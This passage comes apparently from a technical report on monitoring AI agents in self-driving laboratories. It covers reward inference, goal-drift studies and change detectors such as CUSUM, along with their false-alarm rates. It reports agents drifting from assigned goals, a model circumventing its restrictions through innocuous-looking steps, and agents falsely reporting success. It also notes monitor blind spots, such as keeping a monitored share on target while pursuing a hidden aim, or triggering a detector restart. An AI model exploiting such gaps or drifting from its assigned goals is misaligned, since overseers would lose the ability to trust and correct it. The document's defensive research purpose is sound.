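Multiplying the ratios assumes that each choice is drawn independently, given the history and the objective. Earlier results can influence later choices because the history includes them, but the assumption fails if anything other than the history and the objective links the choices.

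Chen and colleagues say that batching couples an agent's decisions, because the agent selects all the experiments as a group. *Maximizing acquisition functions for Bayesian optimization* (2018) explains why this happens in optimisers, where an acquisition function can score a whole set of experiments by the results they might give together. Two nearly identical recipes may each look excellent, but the second adds little once the first is in the batch.

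Suppose a plate holds eight reactions that must all run at the same temperature, and the low-cost region covers only low temperatures. If an agent chooses a high temperature, all eight reactions fall outside the region. The monitor would then double the odds eight times, reaching 256 to 1, because of one decision that justifies at most one doubling.

A different error arises when an optimiser favours variety within a batch. It might put four reactions in the low-cost region and four elsewhere to avoid repetition. If the 70% baseline came from campaigns that ran one experiment at a time, the batch would wrongly look suspicious.

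The correct solution is to calculate the probability of the whole batch as a single choice. That is hard in practice, because there are about 186 billion ways to choose 8 experiments from 100. A cruder option is to count each batch as one observation and compare it with batches from earlier campaigns. One of GPT-5's plate designs at Ginkgo would then count as a single observation, although it could hold 78 recipes.

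### Recovering an acquisition function

Sometimes the log records which experiments were chosen but not the rule for choosing them. Sandholtz, Miyamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Bayesian Optimization*, tried to infer such a rule from the behaviour of 28 people, who each played between 228 and 716 rounds of a search game.

In each round, a player looked for an invisible target inside a nine-inch circle on a screen. Each click had to land within 0.2 inches of the previous one and gave a score that rose as the player got closer to the target. Sandholtz and colleagues analysed only the second click. The first is a blind guess, but the player learns from its score whether moving in that direction raises or lowers the score. The player can use this knowledge by carrying on or turning straight back, or can explore by turning to the side, where the effect on the score is still unknown. The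 scale of the scores changed at random between rounds, so players couldn't calculate this effect.

The researchers fitted three families of acquisition function. Probability of improvement ranks each click by its chance of beating the best score so far by some margin. Expected improvement also factors in the size of the gain. Upper confidence bound uses an optimistic estimate of each score, like the earlier formula m + w × s. Each family has a setting that controls how much it explores.

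For every setting, a program calculated the angle the function would recommend after each first score. The statistical model assumed that a player's angles scatter around the recommended one, and it allowed for an occasional click far from it. Bayes' rule then gave the probability of each function and setting, given all of a player's second clicks.

Upper confidence bound fitted most players best, but some players fitted none of the three families. Player 28 explored a lot and changed direction sharply depending on whether the first click had raised or lowered the score. No setting of any family produces both behaviors. Sandholtz and colleagues then added a minimum amount of exploration, expressed as an angle that the player would never go below. On rounds not used for fitting, this raised player 28's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −78.7 to −33.5. A version with separate minimums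 after good and bad first clicks raised the total log-likelihood across all 28 players from −2,036 to −1,709.

The addition changed what the other settings meant. In the new model, the upper confidence bound setting for 25 of the 28 players gave no weight to uncertainty, so any exploration they did came from the minimum. At that setting, upper confidence bound recommends the same clicks as probability of improvement with a margin of zero, so the data could not favour either. The researchers reported upper confidence bound because it had fitted those players better before the change.

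A simulation in the same paper shows a more serious problem for a monitor. Sandholtz and colleagues generated artificial players from one family and left that family out of the list of possible explanations. The analysis usually kept both of the wrong families as possibilities after 10 rounds of data, but nearly always settled on one after 1,000. A monitor with an incomplete list of objectives could likewise become more confident in a wrong answer as the log grew.

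The game's design also let the researchers assume what players believed after the first click, an advantage most laboratories lack. They could therefore attribute the remaining differences to the acquisition function. A Bayesian optimiser's log can supply those beliefs as the surrogate model, but the monitor has to guess at a language model's beliefs.

### Different objectives, the same experiments

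Even a complete list of objectives doesn't help if two of them call for the same experiments. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. An extreme example is an objective under which every experiment is equally valuable. Any choice is then a best choice, so the objective is consistent with any log at all, provided the monitor assumes only that the agent never picks an inferior option. (The noisy-choice model does better here, because it expects such an agent to choose at random.)

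A subtler example is reward shaping, which adds a reward for moving between states:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward never changes which behaviour is best. Here s is the state before the experiment and s′ is the state after it. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less unless γ = 1.

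Suppose two agents both try to maximize yield, but the second also gains 5 points whenever the reactor heats up and loses 5 whenever it cools down. If every campaign starts and ends with a cold reactor, and later points are not discounted (γ = 1), the extra points always cancel. Both agents would plan the same experiments, so no log could separate them. There would also be no reason to try, because the extra points never affect what the second agent does.

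Other ambiguities are more serious. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much an observer could learn about an agent's reward from unlimited data. If the agent is noisily rational with a known β, its choices determine the reward except for shaping and any change that leaves each action's average reward the same.

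Under that second exception, an objective that nobody would want can go undetected. For example, a faulty valve might ruin half of all runs at random. The assigned objective is to make as much product as possible, and the rival objective is to waste as much as possible.

| Catalyst | Yield if the run works | Runs ruined | Average yield obtained | Average yield lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 60% | 50% | 30 | 30 |
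| G | 40% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| H, on a new line with a better valve | 50% | 10% | 45 | 5 |

While only F and G are available, the two objectives agree on the value of each, so an agent pursuing either objective would favour F by the same amount. Once the laboratory adds H, an agent that wants product should switch to it, while one that wants waste should stay with F. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the outcome probabilities of some experiments change, a reward inferred beforehand may be completely wrong about those experiments.

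Laboratory objectives are nearly always about the outcomes of experiments. If they could depend only on the experiment itself, the ambiguity would disappear. Observing the agent under different conditions can help resolve it, since explanations that predict the same choices in one setting often predict different choices in another. A laboratory can vary the conditions deliberately with a probe experiment.

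A somewhat erratic agent's objective can be easier to infer than a perfect agent's. A perfect agent's choices show only which option it ranks first. If a noisily rational agent picks F over G 90% of the time, the monitor can also estimate how much more it values F. However, Skalse and colleagues caution that this estimate depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form, and real behaviour seldom fits exactly.

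### Beliefs that look like goals

An agent's choices depend on both what it wants and what it expects to happen, and a monitor may be unable to separate the two from the choices alone. Suppose an agent never tests catalyst K. It may want the highest yield and expect K to give only 20%. Or it may expect K to give 70% but want to keep K out of the ranking, so its objective subtracts 50 points for testing it. K is worth 20 points to the agent in both cases, so the choice model gives both explanations the same probability, even though the first calls for better data and the second for an investigation.

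Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into choices, including false beliefs and bad habits. They show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, an agent that seems to seek high yields competently could instead want low yields and always pick the experiment that serves this aim worst.

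Scientists usually rule out such far-fetched alternatives by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't work here, since the upside-down explanation is about as simple as the original. Some useless explanations may be simpler still, such as that the agent wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. To rule these out, an observer has to assume something about the agent's competence that can't be inferred from its behaviour. Their paper is about working out what people want, but the argument applies to any agent whose rationality is unknown.

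New evidence can help. If a chemist tests K and gets 70%, an agent that had merely underestimated it should start to use it. An agent that still avoids K looks more suspicious, although it might think the sample was contaminated. In some cases, though, watching an agent learn makes no difference. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that has no such rewards but starts with suitably different estimates of value. For several learning algorithms, the two update in the same way, and under many decision rules their behaviour is identical. (Wiewiora's result covers only shaping rewards, which are the harmless kind.)

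*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as which of five catalysts to test next. An observer sees the learner's choices but not the payoffs, and tries to infer the learner's possibly biased beliefs about the payoffs. Without further information, the observer can infer nothing else about the payoffs from the choices.

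Knowing the objective doesn't remove the difficulty either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that is tasked with maximising a known measure of success and has learned exactly how two treatments work in ordinary patients. An observer still can't tell which treatment it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed, because two different internal models fit everything observed so far and lead to opposite choices. The same could happen when a laboratory switches to a new supplier or instrument. Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer can sometimes prove that the agent won't make a particular choice, assuming it always picks what it thinks is best.

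Autonomous laboratories can record beliefs directly, which the observers in these papers could not do. An optimiser's surrogate model gives its predicted yield for K, so a reviewer can see whether the prediction explains the avoidance. A language model can write down a prediction before each experiment, but its choices may not follow from that prediction. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the agent reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction, then moved that way anyway. Its belief was correct, and nothing suggests that it wanted to hit the wall.

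Lack of ability can also look like a different goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that an agent in another grid world made fewer optimal moves as the grids grew larger and more crowded. The harder task explains this better than a weaker desire to reach the goal. The agent also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs on grids with no door to unlock, and 75% of its non-optimal moves there went towards the key. A monitor that saw only those moves might infer that the agent wanted keys, but it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so the key seems to have been mostly a distraction. A laboratory agent might similarly be drawn to a well-known reagent that it has no reason to use.

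### Exploration under different objectives

Early in a campaign, many objectives lead to similar experiments. Suppose the assigned objective is the highest yield and the rival is the highest purity. After a few reactions, the surrogate models for both properties predict 50% everywhere, with an uncertainty of 3 percentage points near the tested recipes and 20 elsewhere. If a recipe's score is its prediction plus w times its uncertainty, then at w = 2 a recipe far from those tested scores 50 + 2 × 20 = 90, and one close to them scores 50 + 2 × 3 = 56. An agent pursuing either objective would therefore spread its experiments across recipes far from those already tested.

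The likelihood ratio for each of these choices is 1, so they don't change the odds. In the low-cost example, all 24 choices would have to come from a stage at which the two objectives lead to different choices. A short campaign may be nearly over before it reaches that stage.

Exploration can also be informative, however. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that an agent that already knows the best option will keep choosing it, which reveals little about how it values the others. An agent that is still learning has to try the other options before giving up on them, and the number of times it tries each one is a clue to how it values that option.

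A small example shows how this works. Suppose an optimiser's best catalyst has a settled score of 80, and its uncertainty about any other catalyst is 20/√n after n tests. With w = 2, it keeps testing another catalyst as long as

m + 40/√n > 80

where m is that catalyst's predicted value. If m is 60, the optimiser stops after about 4 tests. If m is 70, it continues for about 16. A monitor can reverse the calculation and estimate from the number of tests how far each catalyst fell short.

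The number of tests an agent runs before giving up on an option could expose a wrong objective. If two catalysts had equal yields but the agent gave up on one after 4 tests and on the other after 16, it was probably judging them by something other than yield. Guo and colleagues prove a trade-off between how much a learner explores and how accurately an observer can estimate the rewards. Their estimators are designed for upper confidence bound algorithms, so a monitor would need to know that the agent works roughly that way. A language model, for example, might stop after 4 tests because it had lost track of the plan.

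### Rejecting the assigned objective without naming another

Much of this ambiguity matters only for determining exactly what the agent is pursuing. A monitor often has the easier job of deciding whether the agent's choices fit the assigned objective. If they clearly don't, people can pause the campaign and investigate without first working out what the agent was doing instead. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that identifying a unique reward is often unnecessary because all the plausible candidates lead to the same decision.

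In the low-cost example, the monitor needs only the 70% baseline. Suppose 10 of 24 choices fall in the region, when the baseline predicts about 17. If the choices are independent, an agent pursuing the assigned objective would make 10 or fewer choices there in about one in 275 campaigns. The calculation doesn't involve a rival explanation, so it also avoids the problem in the simulation by Sandholtz and colleagues, where the true explanation was missing from the list.

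Chemists' own records provide a real example. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied crystals that chemists make from metal oxides and amines, a family of nitrogen-containing molecules. A public database held 5,010 such structures, involving 415 amines. Seventy of the amines (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures.

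Jia and colleagues tested whether popular amines were chosen more often because they worked better. They selected 27 popular amines and 28 that were unpopular or absent from the database. All 55 were commercially available, and the groups did not differ significantly in cost. The team tried about ten randomly generated recipes for each amine, 548 experiments in all. At least one recipe gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and it favored the less popular group, so it would not explain why the other amines were popular.

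Their laboratory's notebooks showed a similar pattern. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions of one type, almost all of them at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe. The random experiments succeeded across a wide range of pH and somewhat more often at higher values.

These records exposed habits that the chemists had never stated and may not have noticed. Jia and colleagues ruled out availability, cost and chance of success as explanations, and concluded that some human influence remained. They didn't claim to know the reason for it. The chemists may have copied what had worked before, or symmetrical molecules may be easier to remember. A monitor could reason about an agent in the same way, by ruling out practical explanations for the experiments it chose.

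A monitor would need a similar baseline, though. The skewed counts alone proved little, because a popular choice can be a good one. Jia and colleagues mention an additive that appears in 36% of the entries in a database of protein structures but has a success rate of 59%, so researchers arguably use it too little. For amines, the convincing evidence came from the random experiments, and a laboratory might have to spend part of its budget on similar ones.

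Software could also pick up these habits. A model trained on the chemists' reactions correctly predicted 69% of new outcomes, compared with 79% for one trained on a smaller set of random reactions. Whenever the two models disagreed, the first predicted failure and the second predicted success. An agent that relied on the first model would tend to avoid unfamiliar conditions. A monitor might correctly report that the agent's choices didn't fit its assigned objective, even though nobody had given it another aim.

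A rejection can also mean that the monitor's model of the assigned objective is wrong. None of the standard functions fitted player 28 in the search game, so a monitor based on them would have raised an alarm. Yet player 28 had the second-highest average gain in score of the 28 players. The player was pursuing the assigned goal unusually well, by a method the researchers hadn't thought of.

People deciding what to do after a rejection will usually want some idea of what the agent was pursuing. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, argues against inferring a single reward, since several may explain the same behaviour. A laboratory could likewise assign probabilities to several possible objectives, and to ordinary explanations such as a bad measurement or a misread instruction, and update them as the campaign continues.

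The more features a monitor checks, the more false alarms it will raise. If it ran the same one-in-275 test on 20 unrelated features of each campaign, it would flag about 7% of sound campaigns. But if it checks only a few features, an agent can depart from its objective in a way that affects none of them. For example, the agent that secretly favours one of six catalysts could put exactly 70% of its experiments in the low-cost region and still give its favourite the best temperatures.

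## Detecting a change of objective during a campaign

The odds calculation in the last section compares objectives over a whole series of choices. If an agent's objective changes partway through, the early choices can hide the change, because 100 ordinary choices can easily outweigh the 20 that followed it. To catch the change before the budget runs out, a monitor has to compare recent choices with the baseline.

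### Goal drift in a simulated investment firm

The best-known measurements of goal drift come from a trading simulation rather than a laboratory. In *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents managed a portfolio for a fictional firm. Each agent's standing instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each three-month step, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell stocks. Some stocks served the assigned goal and the rest served a competing one, such as profit, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

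The researchers then put the agent under pressure. In one version, it received emails from unhappy investors and news of successful competitors, but no direct order to change its goal. In another, they instructed it to pursue profit temporarily as a step towards its real goal, and then to switch back.

The drift score compares each test with a baseline run, in which the same agent had the same goal and no pressure:

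drift = share of budget spent on the assigned goal in the baseline run − the same share in the test run

If the agent spent 80% of its budget on suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A negative difference counts as zero. A second score covers inaction, such as failing to sell the profitable but polluting stocks after the switch back.

All four models drifted to some extent. Their drift scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and the prompt was plain, and a more emphatic prompt reduced them considerably. In the tests that required a switch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Scores were generally higher for inaction than for action. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since all four models date from 2024 and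 Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer ones.

The findings on what causes drift have held up better. Padding the agent's context with meaningless text to push the original instruction much further back caused little drift in most cases. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with nonsense caused more. This suggests that the agents were imitating their own past behaviour rather than losing track of a distant instruction, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

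*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had the new model continue the run for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests.

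The effect depended on the setting. In a second simulation, where the agent prioritized patients in an emergency room, most of the newer models recovered from the inherited drift. These models are no longer the latest, so how they ranked matters less than how the drift was passed on. If a laboratory upgraded its agent's model halfway through a campaign, the new model could adopt a drifted aim from the old one's notes, even if it would never have drifted by itself.

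### From investments to wells

Multiplying the drift score by the number of measurements in a campaign converts it into a number of experiments. In the earlier example, an agent had 40 measurements to find the conditions that give the most dye, but it drifted towards repeating wells with clean signals. Suppose 32 of the 40 measurements (80%) go to untested wells in baseline runs, but only 24 (60%) do in this campaign. The drift score is 0.2, or eight measurements. In a campaign of 20 injections, the same score would be four injections.

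A single score for the whole campaign can hide when the change happened. If 24 of the first 30 measurements went to untested wells and none of the last ten did, the campaign's score is still 0.2, but the last ten alone would score 0.8. Menon and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the agent's holdings at each step instead of its total purchases, which also let the score return to zero if the agent recovered.

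Drift through inaction can also happen in a laboratory. Suppose an operator changes the objective from purity to yield while 15 purity experiments are still in the queue. An agent that requests sensible new experiments but never cancels the queued ones will spend much of its budget on the old objective, and a monitor that checks only new requests will miss it.

Nobody appears to have tested the score on a laboratory agent, and it may not work as well there. Every stock in the simulation served one goal or the other, whereas repeating a promising well improves the data and may also help find the best conditions. The right share also changes during a campaign. Late repeats of the leading candidates are often good practice, so it is better to compare the last ten measurements with the last ten of other campaigns than with an overall average.

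### What to track

A laboratory with a good log could track at least five quantities. Each can change for innocent reasons.

| Quantity | Possible sign of drift | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget spent in each region of the search space | The share moves away from the region that the objective favours | A new result has made another region more promising |
| Information gained per unit of cost | The agent pays for experiments that teach it little | The campaign is nearly over and little remains to learn |
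| Repeats | The agent keeps measuring one candidate whose result is already clear | The instrument has become noisy |
| Refused requests | The agent keeps asking for something off limits | The agent is learning to use the software |
| Departures from the stated plan | The agent abandons planned experiments without giving a reason | The early results have made the plan pointless |

*Return on Experiment* (2026) offers a way to calculate the second quantity by dividing the information gained by the cost. One of its measures of information is the fall in the surrogate model's average variance (the square of its uncertainty). If a reaction costs 5 units and reduces the average variance from 100 to 90, its return is 10 / 5 = 2. If repeating a clean well costs the same and reduces the variance from 90 to 89.5, the return is only 0.1. The measure counts a failed reaction as useful if it rules something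 out, whereas a monitor based on yield would count it as wasted. However, the measure is meant for comparing search strategies, not for detecting drift.

Repeats matter because drift often begins with a reasonable intermediate task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal, and gives the example of an agent that keeps searching a topic after it has found what it needs. The agent that came to value clean data above dye would fit this description.

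Some computational research systems already check for departures from a plan. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a language model supervises other research agents, with instructions to keep each one on its approved direction for at least 60 time steps and not to suggest directions of its own. The agent in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) questions itself once an hour, for example about whether it has silently dropped some of its main experiments. That may help an agent that has forgotten part of its plan, but an agent whose priorities have changed would judge itself by the new ones.

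An alarm on any of these quantities does not show the cause. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose later contexts no longer contain the goal from one that still has the goal but has lost the link between it and the thing it refers to. In a laboratory, the second agent might know that it should improve "the lead catalyst" but work on the wrong vial. Both agents would get the same drift score, but repeating the objective in every prompt could help the first, while the second would need clearer labels.

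### The CUSUM detector

The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which dates from 1954, is a standard way to detect a change in a series. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. The total never falls below zero, and an alarm is raised when it reaches a threshold.

The earlier low-cost example supplies the numbers. An agent pursuing the assigned objective puts 70% of its experiments in the low-cost region, and one that has stopped caring about cost puts 40% there. Each choice adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

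- inside the region: ln(0.40 / 0.70) ≈ −0.56
- outside the region: ln(0.60 / 0.30) ≈ +0.69

If S_t is the total after choice t, the rule is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + the value for choice t)

The table follows eight choices, starting from zero.

| Choice | Region | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inside | −0.56 | 0 (reset from −0.56) |
| 2 | Outside | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Inside | −0.56 | 0.13 |
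| 4 | Inside | −0.56 | 0 (reset from −0.43) |
| 5 | Outside | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 6 | Outside | +0.69 | 1.39 |
| 7 | Inside | −0.56 | 0.83 |
| 8 | Outside | +0.69 | 1.52 |

With a threshold of 4.6, five more choices outside the region in a row would raise the alarm.

The reset lets the method detect a change quickly. While the agent pursues its assigned objective, the total tends to fall by about 0.18 per choice. Without the reset, it would be near −18 after 100 such choices. If the objective then changed, the total would rise by 0.19 per choice and take about 96 choices to get back to zero. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, gives the same reason for the reset.

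Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The average delay is roughly the threshold divided by 0.192, the average gain per choice after the change. The average number of choices between false alarms is at least e raised to the power of the threshold.

| Threshold | Average delay after a change | Average gap between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | About 24 choices | At least about 100 choices |
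| 9.2 | About 48 choices | At least about 10,000 choices |

Doubling the threshold doubles the delay but squares the guaranteed gap between false alarms. With these two rates, the actual gaps are longer than guaranteed, closer to 900 and 90,000 choices. When the rates before and after the change are known exactly, no detector with the same gap between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than a CUSUM. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to manage the memories of language-model agents, cites the original proofs.

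GPT-5's campaign at Ginkgo included 29,527 recipes. Suppose a monitor treated each recipe as a separate choice and GPT-5 never changed its aim. A threshold of 4.6 could produce as many as 295 false alarms, though about 33 is more likely. A threshold of 9.2 would produce at most three, and probably none. A threshold of 14.9 would keep the chance of even one false alarm below 1%. At that threshold, the monitor would take about 78 choices on average to detect a real change, which is as many recipes as GPT-5 could put on one plate.

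If the monitor instead counts each plate as one choice, as it should for a batch, a threshold of 9.2 means a delay of about 48 plates, or a tenth of the project. A monitor could shorten this delay by modelling how whole plates normally vary, but it would need many ordinary plates to learn from.

Gradual drift takes longer to detect than a sudden change. In this example, the total tends to rise only when the share of low-cost experiments drops below about 55%. If the share falls from 70% to 40% by one percentage point per choice, the alarm comes about 47 choices after the drift starts, instead of 24. If the drift stops at 56%, the total does not tend to rise, and any alarm is due to chance. A laboratory can run a second CUSUM tuned to a smaller change, but that one will take much longer to raise an alarm.

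### Other detectors and how well they perform

A Bayesian change-point method calculates the probability that a change has already happened, using an estimate of how often changes occur. Suppose the laboratory expects one change per 1,000 choices, and the first seven choices of a campaign fall outside the low-cost region. The CUSUM total reaches 4.85, enough for an alarm at a threshold of 4.6, but the Bayesian method gives a probability of only about 20%. This probability is more useful than the CUSUM total to someone deciding whether to stop a campaign, but it depends on the estimated rate of change, for which a laboratory would have little evidence.

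Both methods need to know what ordinary choices look like. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that this is impractical for free-form text, where nobody can specify the distribution of ordinary entries. It instead has the monitor make notional bets that the data have changed, at odds that would be fair if they hadn't. A large profit is evidence of a change. A laboratory might use such a method on an agent's notes and keep the CUSUM for quantities it can count.

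Learned detectors use past logs to learn what normal behaviour looks like. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a small neural network on healthy runs of tool-using agents. The network predicts features of the agent's next step, such as its wording and tool use, and a CUSUM adds up the prediction errors. When Dubey inserted abrupt changes of goal into the agents' runs, the detector caught 66–86% of them in four of the five collections that included this fault. No detector of this type caught slow drift. The detector also depended heavily on the agent it was trained on. When it was moved from one language model to another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, though retraining on the new model largely fixed this.

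A language model can review the log, but results vary widely. Dubey found that one such reviewer caught 54.8% of all failures but all 21 changes of goal. In *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer caught 95.4% of coding agents that broke security rules, usually within three steps of the violation. Language models wrote those runs, which included acts such as stealing data that are much easier to recognise than a slightly odd choice of catalyst. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose models struggled to tell abnormal runs from normal ones, and that a model trained for the task did better.

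*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when they have failed. When each method was allowed to flag 10% of runs, a simple text classifier found 72% of these cases and the best language-model reviewer found 13%. The language-model reviewers tended to accept reports that sounded confident.

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to propose violations of research integrity and another to verify them. On 60 long runs by research agents, the two models found 83.3% of the violations that human experts had marked, and 87.1% of their findings were correct. In 300 other runs, the violations they found were most often misleading reports of the work. They found at least one violation in 299 of those runs, so an alarm triggered by any violation would go off on almost every run.

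| Detector | What it was looking for | Share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with CUSUM (Dubey) | Abrupt changes of goal | 66–86% in four of five collections | Threshold set for 5% of healthy runs, but 17% in one later test |
| Language-model reviewer (Dubey) | Several kinds of failure | 54.8% | 5.2% of healthy runs |
| Language-model reviewer (Felicia and colleagues) | Security violations | 95.4% | 5.6% of clean runs |
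| 847 fixed text patterns (Felicia and colleagues) | Security violations | 86.1% | 77.8% of clean runs |
| Text classifier (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*) | False reports of success | 72% | Half of all flags |
| Two language models (Siow and colleagues) | Violations of research integrity | 83.3% | 12.9% of findings |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the tasks and definitions differ. Even a single row can mislead. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults that left an agent's final reply unchanged, then showed a reviewer model only the user's request and that reply. The model flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it had not detected the faults, because it flagged the same share of the original, correct runs, where the text was identical. When instructed to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and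 none of 100 correct runs. Any laboratory that tests a detector should report how often the detector flags matching campaigns that have no fault.

None of these tests involved choosing physical experiments, and no published account describes a laboratory that runs a change detector on its agent's choices. The closest systems are in computing. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses one agent to watch long machine-learning runs for deadlock and another to block invalid ways of improving a score. The Toronto checks cover budgets, permissions and approved methods, but not aims. In July 2026, *Beyond Component Testing* still listed early detection of drift across an agent's whole run as an open question.

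### Where a baseline comes from

The obvious source for the 70% baseline in the CUSUM example is earlier campaigns, but a small number of them gives a poor estimate. If the 70% comes from 100 independent choices, the true figure could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. If it comes from 24, the range is about 52% to 88%. The CUSUM total begins to climb when the rate falls below 55%, so a sound agent with a true rate near 52% could set off the alarm just because the baseline was wrong.

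The best baseline for an optimisation algorithm is the algorithm itself, since a reviewer can recompute its choices from a good log. A mismatch between the recomputed and logged choices points to a bug, a missing record or interference, and the comparison needs no statistics unless the algorithm has a random element. For a language-model agent, the laboratory could fit an optimiser to the same results and measure how far the agent's choices depart from the optimiser's. This comparison is weaker because the agent may draw on chemical knowledge that the optimiser lacks. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compares the two kinds of agent on a small colour-mixing task, and cheap tasks like this could show how much their choices normally differ.

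The third source is replay, in which the same agent runs the campaign again on archived data. The Toronto team left its agent, analysis tools and software checks unchanged and replaced only the instrument with a simulator. With budgets of 8 to 24 injections, the agent spent 10 to 24 minutes reasoning per replay, whereas a real campaign of eight injections would take about two hours of instrument time. Liu and colleagues had data for every well on the plate, so the simulator could return a result for any request. Most archives have gaps, and an agent that requests an experiment nobody ran will get no result.

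A laboratory could also replay a suspicious decision by giving 50 fresh copies of the agent the history up to that point and counting what they choose. The inherited drift in the trading simulation suggests doing this twice, once with the agent's notes and once without. Suppose 45 of the 50 copies choose an untested well when they see only the objective and the measurements, but only 15 do when they also see the notes. The notes would then be the likely source of the drift, and deleting them might be enough to fix it.

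OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that found ways around its restrictions by taking steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can interrupt it. To test the new safeguards, the company replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. OpenAI notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, because the model is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. This is a reason to run each replay many times when establishing a baseline.

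Past campaigns and replays can reveal a change in the agent's goal, but not a goal that was wrong from the first experiment, because that goal will already be part of the baseline of normal behavior.

### Innocent changes

Conditions in a laboratory change constantly. Chen and colleagues treat this as the default in autonomous laboratories and argue that software has to detect the changes and adapt to them. A monitor that doesn't account for these changes will wrongly attribute their effects to the agent.

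Suppose the laboratory buys a reagent that works best in the expensive part of the search space. An agent looking for a good catalyst at a reasonable cost might then correctly reduce the share of its experiments in the low-cost region to 50%. The CUSUM total, still based on a 70% share, would rise by about 0.07 per choice and set off an alarm within about 70 choices.

New data can have a similar effect without any purchase. In Óptima's computational search for laser materials, the agent started with 360 candidates. After 16 successful results, it applied a fixed rule and expanded the list to 2,592. The original candidates made up 14% of the new list, so a monitor tracking their share of the agent's choices could have reported a large shift. A larger budget can also change the search, as it did in the Toronto replay where the agent worked through the plate in order.

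The best remedy is to recompute the baseline at every step, as in the odds calculation, but this requires the full decision record. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests monitoring language models for changes in behaviour given everything that came before, rather than changes in overall averages. A simpler approach is to restart the CUSUM with a new baseline whenever the log shows an approved change.

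Restarting has risks. If the laboratory approves a change every 20 choices, a detector with an average delay of 24 will seldom have time to detect anything before it restarts. An agent that can request new reagents or redefine its search space could also trigger a restart, deliberately or not, just as evidence was building up. It would be safer to restart only after changes that people initiated, and to keep a second total that never restarts and has a higher threshold.

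### How many alarms would be real

Misdirected goals may be much rarer than faults, which were assumed earlier to occur at a rate of one in twenty, and this would make false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose one campaign in 1,000 is misdirected and the detector catches 90% of those. Out of 100,000 campaigns, 100 would be misdirected and the detector would flag 90 of them. Any false alarms would come from the other 99,900.

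| False-alarm rate per sound campaign | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

The reviewer tested by Felicia and colleagues shows the same effect. In their data, 8.1% of runs were bad, and they calculated that about 60% of its alarms would be true at that rate. If only one run in 1,000 were bad, 1.7% of its alarms would be true.

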